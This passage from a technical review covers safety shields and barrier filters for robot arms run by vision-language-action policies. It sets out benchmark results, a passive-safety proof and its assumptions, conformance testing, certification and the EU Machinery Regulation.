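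The arm can still get stuck even when the fallback moves it away from obstacles. On a real arm with an obstacle on its usual path, the unfiltered policy succeeded in 52% of 25 runs and hit something in every run. With X-Safe, it hit nothing and succeeded in 44%, but successful runs took 97 seconds instead of 54. In the failed runs, the policy repeatedly moved the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback moved it back.

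X-Safe's guarantee is statistical. When the test passes, there is at most a 0.5% chance that more than 2% of the region's volume is in collision. This limits the risk of a single action only if the policy is equally likely to choose any point in the region, which isn't true of a policy that keeps heading for one corner. X-Safe takes extra samples around the planned motion to reduce this risk. It can handle an object that appears during the task and then stays put, but Beaudin and colleagues leave handling people to future work.

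### Barrier filters for vision-language-action models

A barrier filter must be told which objects are obstacles, and this depends on the task. If the robot has to pick up a bowl, the bottle beside it is an obstacle but the bowl is not. In AEGIS, the filter by Hu and colleagues, a separate vision-language model identifies the one object most likely to be in the way, based on the instruction and the scene. The software locates that object with depth cameras, then encloses it in one ellipsoid and the gripper in another. The barrier condition keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

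To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of 1,600 simulated episodes with an obstacle near the target or on the way to it. They ran the tests with π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model. The filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 19% to 78%, and task success from 51% to 68%. Success rose because the unfiltered arm often knocked an obstacle onto the object it needed. Steering can therefore help a pretrained policy when it would otherwise hit a stationary obstacle.

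The theorem guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the model names the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. Collisions still occurred in 22% of episodes, either because these conditions were not met or because a part of the arm that the theorem does not cover hit something. The obstacle's ellipsoid can be too small, for example, because the software discards the furthest fifth of the obstacle's measured points as noise.

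AEGIS chooses and measures the obstacle once, at the start of the task, because the vision-language model is too slow to run continuously. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to tell targets from obstacles. A vision-language-action model contains many attention heads, components that weight some parts of the image more than others. In π0.5, one head reliably concentrates on the object the arm is heading for. The paper's filter, KNOWS, reads this head at every step, takes the object with the most attention as the target, and treats all other tracked objects as obstacles. If no object clearly stands out, it treats every tracked object as an obstacle.

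KNOWS was tested on a version of SafeLIBERO with added moving obstacles and compared with a filter that receives the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updates it. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the arm hit something in 27% of episodes with KNOWS, 71% with the other filter and 76% with no filter. It completed the task without a collision in 56% of episodes with KNOWS, 26% with the other filter and 21% with no filter.

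KNOWS is the only one of these barrier filters for vision-language-action models that its designers tested with moving obstacles, but it is still far from a shield for people. The obstacles moved more slowly than the arm and stopped after 1.5 seconds. The barrier condition uses each obstacle's current position but ignores its speed, and a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 10 centimetres between two commands. The tracker detects objects the robot can handle, so it would probably need retraining to detect a person's arm. KNOWS protects only the gripper, and Park and colleagues call its condition a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate.

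### Correcting a chunk while the model generates it

AEGIS and KNOWS both correct an action after the model has finished it. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes a method that corrects actions while the model is still generating them. π0.5 produces a chunk of ten actions by refining random noise over ten rounds. After each round, the method's program adds up the planned movements to predict where the gripper will go. If the path comes too close to an obstacle, the program finds the smallest change to the whole chunk that restores the required distance. The model then continues refining the corrected chunk, so the remaining actions can adjust to the detour, and the arm can start to turn well before it reaches the obstacle.

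On SafeLIBERO, this method avoided collisions in 83% of episodes and completed the task in 82%, compared with 78% and 68% for AEGIS. The difference was largest in long tasks, where the success rate was 77%, compared with 44% for AEGIS. This fits the idea that repeated last-moment corrections push a policy further from its training data. But the comparison favours the new method, which received the obstacles' exact positions from the simulator. The AEGIS figures are those in its original paper, where it had to find the obstacles with its cameras.

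Even with exact positions, the arm hit something in 17% of episodes. The calculation assumes that the gripper moves exactly as commanded, and it covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit an obstacle. English and colleagues used only stationary objects and offer no guarantee for the whole arm.

### Training a policy to tolerate detours

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, change the demonstrations rather than the filter. Their method, InteR-VLA, starts with 50 ordinary demonstrations of a task and adds 150 that reach the same goal by different routes. In one version, the demonstrators follow paths that are curved or shifted left or right, with no obstacle present. In the other, they go over or round an obstacle that blocks the direct route. The researchers train the model without a filter, then add a barrier filter like AEGIS when the robot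 is in use.

Two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, were tested on a real arm. The tasks were putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. The table shows how many of 20 runs succeeded without a collision. All the models were trained on the same number of demonstrations.

| Model and task | Ordinary demonstrations, no filter | Ordinary demonstrations, filter | Varied paths, filter | Paths round an obstacle, filter |
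|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 0 | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| π0.5, drawer | 0 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 0 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 0 | 8 | 14 | 18 |

After ordinary training, π0.5 completed only one run in 20 with the filter on, though the filter prevented every collision (second column of results). Without the filter, it completed 6 of the sponge runs and 9 of the drawer runs but hit the obstacle every time. Varied demonstrations restored most of the lost ability, even when none of them contained an obstacle. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. When π0.5 learned detours only in the sponge task, it completed 65% of drawer runs under the filter, compared with 5% after ordinary training.

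Training on varied demonstrations does not replace the filter. With the filter switched off, the retrained versions of π0.5 avoided the obstacle in only 80% and 65% of sponge runs, and in 50% and 35% when the obstacle was unlike those in training. The filter models objects but not people, and it covers only the gripper. InteR-VLA also requires someone to record new demonstrations and train the model further, while PACS works with an existing policy that has suitable inputs and outputs.

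Huang and colleagues argue that braking on the path is too restrictive when the path is blocked. Their argument is convincing for their tasks, where a braking arm would have to wait until the policy chose another route. However, they did not run PACS for comparison or test their policies beside a moving hand, where PACS did much better than steering.

The two approaches could work together, though none of these papers tested the combination. A policy that has learned several routes could plan the detour round a box, and a braking shield could then test the resulting chunk against every position a nearby person could reach. A mistake in the detour might delay the task or knock over the box, but the shield would still stop the arm before the person could touch it.

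## What can be guaranteed, and on which assumptions

A braking shield gives the same guarantee whether the policy learned from demonstrations, learned from rewards or picks its actions at random. This guarantee is a theorem, so it applies only when the theorem's assumptions about the person, the arm and the software hold.

### The theorem and its proof

For speed and separation monitoring, the theorem is:

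- If the arm starts at rest and the assumptions hold, then at every later moment the arm is either at rest or not touching anyone.

Liu, Roehm and colleagues, in *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments*, call this property passive safety and establish it for a wheeled robot among pedestrians.

In the proof, a plan is a motion that starts from the arm's current state and ends with the arm at rest. A plan is verified if the arm's reachable occupancy and the person's do not overlap at any moment before the arm stops. The proof shows that the shield has a verified plan at the start of every cycle:

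1. At the start of the first cycle, the arm is at rest and its plan is to stay there. Nothing moves, so the plan is verified.
2. Suppose the shield has a verified plan at time tₖ. During the next cycle, the arm carries out the first few milliseconds of it. The arm and the person each stay inside their computed sets, and the sets do not overlap, so the two cannot touch while the arm is moving.
3. If a new trajectory passes the test before tₖ₊₁, it becomes the plan. It starts from the state the arm has reached by then and ends in a stop.
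4. If no new trajectory passes in time, the arm continues with the rest of the old plan, which also ends in a stop.

Either way, the shield has a verified plan at tₖ₊₁. A verified plan in one cycle therefore guarantees one in the next, and since the first cycle has one, every cycle does by induction.

The arm can safely continue with an old plan even if the person has moved since the shield tested it, because the test covered every position the person could reach before the arm finished stopping.

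The same proof works for Thumm and colleagues' shield, which permits weak contact. Its plans count as verified if, at every moment, either the sets do not overlap or the arm's energy is below the limit for that contact. If a whole plan meets this condition, the part left after any cycle does too.

### Why the policy does not matter

The policy only influences which trajectory the shield tests next. The proof covers both outcomes of that test, so it holds regardless of how the policy learned, how accurate it is or what its cameras show. Even if the policy aimed for people, the arm would stop before it touched anyone, though it might spend most of its time braking.

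The guarantee holds only if every motor command passes through the shield and the policy cannot change the shield's settings, such as the assumed weight of the load. If the policy can close the gripper's fingers on a person's hand while the arm is standing still, the robot is not at rest, so the shield has to treat the fingers as moving parts.

### Why a short look-ahead is enough

In the braking example, the shield checks less than a quarter of a second ahead, yet the theorem's guarantee has no time limit. Thumm and Althoff attribute this to every failsafe trajectory ending in a state that is safe for as long as the arm stays in it. Inala, Ma and colleagues apply the same idea to cars in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021). They call a state recoverable if backup manoeuvres, such as braking, lead safely from it to a state in which everyone can remain indefinitely. Their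 shield lets the car's ordinary controller act only if the next state is recoverable.

A look-ahead that does not end in a stop gives no such protection. Suppose a program only checks whether the gripper will hit something in the next 0.05 seconds. At 1.4 metres per second, the gripper covers 7 centimetres in that time, so the program would first detect a collision with a stationary hand when the hand was 7 centimetres away, but the gripper needs 16 centimetres to stop.

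The tested motion also has to include commands already sent to the motors but not yet carried out. Liu and colleagues simulated a robot with a control delay of 100 milliseconds. The shield can't change the earlier commands that the robot carries out during this delay, so they add those commands to the start of the trajectory they test.

### The assumptions

The table lists what has to be true for the theorem to apply to a real arm.

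| Assumption | What supports it | How it can fail | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pose error stays below a known limit | Accuracy tests of motion capture; statistical calibration for cameras | The tracker mistakes an object for a joint or misses a person | The shield may approve a motion into someone |
| The sensor delay stays below a known limit | Timing measurements | The computer or network is overloaded | The person could be 2 cm further away from the measured position for every extra 10 ms |
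| Nobody moves faster than the assumed speed | ISO 13855; recordings of human movement | Someone reaches very quickly, runs or falls | The person may touch the arm before it stops |
| The arm stays close to its planned path | Conformance tests of the robot model | The load is heavier than expected, or friction changes | A link leaves the space the shield checked |
| The arm brakes as hard as planned | The manufacturer's limits; stopping tests | The brakes wear, or the power fails | The arm stops late or leaves its path |
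| Commands reach the motors on time | Measured computing times | The computer freezes or a cable fails | The arm may not receive its verified stop |
| The software is correct | Published proofs; code review; tests | A programmer makes a mistake, or memory is corrupted | The shield may approve any motion |

When an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but a collision may still not happen. For example, a hand moving faster than the assumed 2 metres per second reaches a moving arm only if it is also close to the arm and heading roughly straight towards it.

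Failures that the software can detect are less dangerous. Joint sensors show when the arm has strayed from its path, and time stamps show when an image is late. If a wrist appears outside the ball that the shield predicted for it a moment earlier, either the person moved faster than the shield assumed or the tracker made an error. The shield could then brake immediately, though the person might already be too close. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring their pedestrian model in this way and switching to a more cautious one when someone exceeds its limits. No similar check reveals a tracker that consistently reports an elbow in the wrong place.

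The guarantee still holds if a safety check finishes late, because the arm then brakes. But braking requires something to send the stored stop to the motors. If the same computer runs the checks and sends the stop, and it freezes, the arm may never receive the stop. The motor controller therefore needs its own rule for stopping when commands no longer arrive.

A brake weaker than the shield assumes reduces the safety margin because both the arm and the person can move further before the arm stops. If the joint in the braking example can brake at only 8 rad/s² instead of 10, the stop takes 0.27 seconds instead of 0.225. The gripper travels 3 centimetres further and a hand could travel 9 centimetres further, so the separation distance the shield calculates is 12 centimetres too short.

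Software errors are hard to rule out because the proof covers the algorithm, not the program the arm runs. Liu and colleagues computed their reachable sets with a program called CORA, and they acknowledge that nobody had formally proved CORA correct. Listing two joints in the wrong order or entering a length in the wrong unit could invalidate every check without producing an error message.

### Testing the models against measurements

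Reachset conformance testing, which Pereira and Althoff applied to models of human movement, also works for models of robots. Engineers record the arm carrying out a range of motions and compute every output the model allows for the same commands. Suppose the model allows a joint angle between 0.498 and 0.502 radians at some moment, and the sensor reads 0.503. The model then fails the test, and the engineers have to correct it or allow for more uncertainty.

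If the model's sets contain everything the real arm can do, a motion that is safe for the model is also safe for the arm. Adding too much uncertainty to the model makes the shield brake unnecessarily, so the aim is to add just enough for the sets to contain the arm's behaviour. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, describe a method that simultaneously finds the model's parameters and the uncertainty it needs. The method also covers robots that touch things, whose behaviour changes abruptly on contact. They demonstrated it on two robots with three joints each.

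A conformant model only has to contain the measurements made so far. A worn gearbox, cold grease or a new tool could produce errors absent from the recordings, so an operator would have to repeat the tests from time to time. In their experiments on weak contact, Thumm and colleagues used a standard feedback controller and assumed a limit on its error. They cite earlier work on another controller as evidence that such limits can be obtained.

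Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their pedestrian model, which limits people to a speed of 2 m/s and an acceleration of 0.6 m/s². They compared its predictions for up to 1.6 seconds ahead with the paths of 420 pedestrians on a street in Zurich. The model passed 19,843 of 20,084 tests, or 98.8%. In 229 of the 241 failures, the person moved faster than 2 m/s, and in the other 12, the person changed direction too abruptly.

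A theorem about every possible movement requires a pass rate of 100%, though this one would be excellent for an ordinary forecast. Liu and colleagues therefore restrict the model to places where people only walk and do not turn suddenly, and suggest that a production plant could enforce this. Elsewhere, a designer has to raise the limits and accept larger sets.

### Three different guarantees

Shields for robot arms offer three kinds of guarantee, and each needs its own evidence in addition to the assumptions about the arm and the software.

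| Guarantee | What else it needs | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| No contact while the arm is moving | A limit on human speed | A person touches the stationary arm |
| No contact above an energy limit | A limit on human speed; injury limits; a model of surfaces that could trap someone; people who do not move into the arm | A weak impact, which may hurt |
| At most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour | Recordings that represent how people move near the arm | A harmful collision on rare occasions |

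The no-contact guarantee is the strongest, and it implies the energy guarantee because a stationary arm has no kinetic energy. The energy guarantee allows handovers and faster work close to people, but it relies on injury thresholds that come partly from tests on pig tissue.

Both guarantees are conditional, and neither specifies how often the conditions fail, so "provably safe" does not mean zero risk. Thumm and colleagues calculated a failure rate for their camera system, which covers one condition, the prediction of the person's position. They assumed that the arm, the brakes and the software work.

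A low hourly failure rate can still matter across many robots. A thousand arms that each run for 4,000 hours a year would run for four million hours in total, so the limit would allow almost four dangerous failures a year. The true number could be far lower, because the limit is an upper bound.

The guarantee on the failure rate depends on the policy, because people adjust their movements to what the arm does. After installing a new policy, a manufacturer can still rely on the worst-case proof but would need new evidence for the failure rate.

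### What the guarantees leave out

Under speed and separation monitoring, a person can walk into a stationary arm and be hurt. The shield may also hold the arm in place, because while someone leans against a link, every motion starts with the arm overlapping the space the person could occupy. Every motion therefore fails the shield's check, even one that would move the arm away. If the arm is blocking someone's way out, another person may have to move it by hand or with a separate control. A shield that permits weak contact could let the arm back away slowly.

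The arm's capsules also have to enclose whatever it is carrying, because a long tool could hit someone the arm itself would miss. The same applies to anything a person is carrying.

An object is no longer part of the arm once the gripper drops it. A half-kilogram tin that falls one metre onto a foot lands with about 4.9 joules of energy, ten times the limit for a blunt impact on a hand. If the gripper was moving at 1.4 metres per second when it dropped the tin, the tin lands about 60 centimetres further along, possibly outside the space the shield checked. Braking can itself cause the drop if the grip isn't firm enough to hold the load as the gripper decelerates, at up to 7 m/s² in the braking example.

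Energy limits cover only mechanical injury. A soldering iron can burn a hand without moving, and soup can spill if the arm carrying it stops too abruptly. The limits partly cover a knife, because they differ for sharp and blunt shapes, but only if someone has told the shield that the gripper is holding one.

A shield also has no information about the purpose of a movement. It would allow an arm to slowly and gently hand someone the wrong medicine, put peanuts in the food of a person with an allergy, or switch off a medical device. Preventing these harms requires checks on the task itself.

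The theorem does not guarantee that the arm will finish its work. It establishes a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, but not a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually does. An arm that never moves would satisfy the safety condition. Römer and colleagues prove that their shield meets this condition, but they can only measure how often the policy succeeds with the shield running.

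### When stopping is not safe

The induction needs a state in which the robot can remain safely. For an arm bolted to a table, this is usually a standstill, because its brakes can hold it there without further control.

Inala and colleagues point out that stopping a car on a motorway can be more dangerous than driving on, so the backup manoeuvre may have to include pulling over first. The car also cannot be guaranteed safe against everything other drivers could physically do, because it would have to keep an enormous distance from them. Inala and colleagues therefore assume that a driver who can no longer be sure of avoiding a crash will take one of a set of evasive actions, such as braking at a minimum rate, and the guarantee covers only drivers who do so.

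A walking humanoid robot cannot safely freeze mid-step. If its joints lock while its weight is in front of its feet, it falls. When a uniform column 1.3 metres tall topples, its top hits the floor at about 6 metres per second, so stopping the robot this way could injure someone nearby. Its failsafe trajectory has to end in a stance it can hold, which may take another step or two. If that takes one second, a person moving at 2 metres per second can cover 2 metres, compared with 45 centimetres during the arm's stop. The robot also has to keep balancing after it has stopped, so a power failure remains dangerous.

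In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict whether a Unitree G1 humanoid would lose its balance. Their measure of balance combines body height and orientation, and one task adds the distance to a moving obstacle. On the real robot, the network raised the alarm before the fall or collision, when it predicted that the robot could no longer recover.

A shield would have to act before that point. It would also need a proven boundary, and this one is learned. To evaluate the network's predictions, Chen and colleagues assumed that a robot still safe at the end of a trial would remain safe, which they acknowledge may not always hold. The network could warn a humanoid's controller of trouble, but it cannot replace the verified stop in the proof.

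### What certification needs beyond the proof

A proof shows that a design is safe if its parts work. Certification also asks what happens when they do not.

ISO 10218 applies to the whole application, so the designer also has to deal with burns and dropped objects, which a shield does not cover. Such applications commonly need performance level d, and the entire chain from the sensor to the brakes has to meet it.

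The shields in the research papers were built to test algorithms. If a single computer runs the shield, a memory fault could change the result of a check from "fail" to "pass". The theorem would still hold for the algorithm, but the arm would keep moving. In a two-channel system, a second computer repeats the calculation, and the arm stops if the results differ.

A shield lets most of the safety assessment leave out the policy. An assessor cannot trace how a network with billions of parameters will behave, but an engineer can inspect the short calculations that make up the shield's geometry. A manufacturer could also update the policy without repeating the proof, as long as the shield and its assumptions stayed the same. The assessment must still cover any neural network that locates the person, because the shield relies on it.

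### The EU Machinery Regulation

Machines sold in the European Union must also meet legal requirements. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) starts to apply and repeals the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a document from the Northern Ireland Assembly. The directive is therefore still in force in early December 2026.

The new regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components that have "self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning. Cristal Standards (2025) describes a broad interpretation of this rule, which covers a model with fixed parameters if training produced its behaviour. Under that interpretation, the camera system's networks would need independent assessment even if they stop learning before they are sold. The rule would probably not apply to a shield that uses motion capture and reachable sets, because it contains no learned component.

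The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI systems. In July 2026, the EU moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of these requirements no longer apply directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the provisions these must reflect, including risk management, human oversight, and the reporting of serious incidents. Until specific standards exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, notes that the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

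The same reform changed the definition of a safety component, which could affect learned policies. An AI system now counts as one if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A manufacturer might argue that a policy under a shield meets neither condition, because the shield prevents the policy's mistakes from hurting anyone. That argument is reasonable for collisions, but it does not work when the arm carries boiling water, because the shield does not prevent spills.

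### What has been certified

None of the papers on shields for learned robot arms reports a certified system. Thumm and colleagues call their camera-based framework certifiable, although its single channel does not meet Category 3.

Three-dimensional separation monitoring can be certified. The testing organisation TÜV Rheinland certified *FreeMove*, a commercial system from the American company Veo Robotics, for performance level d, Category 3, according to the company's announcement, *Veo Robotics Announces ISO Safety Certification for FreeMove, Available Now* (2021). The system uses up to eight sensors that measure distance by timing reflected light. According to Intel, its software identifies the robot, workpieces, people and hidden regions, then slows or stops the robot as needed.

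The research systems lack the hardware checks that Veo Robotics describes. According to the company, each sensor has two imagers so that the system can check every pixel, and the computer has two motherboards, which a separate safety processor monitors. In Robotics 24/7's *Veo Robotics Obtains ISO Safety Certification for FreeMove*, the company's chief executive, Patrick Sobalvarro, says this took four years.

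The certificate applies to that product, so a shield with its own tracker and software would need a separate assessment. *FreeMove* also follows the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2, which the 2025 edition has replaced. A manufacturer could run an uncertified shield inside a certified system such as *FreeMove*. The certified system would provide the protection that the assessor recognises, and the shield would slow the arm earlier and more smoothly. But the certified system would still set how close people could come before the arm had to stop, so the arm would lose much of the efficiency that a shield is meant to provide.
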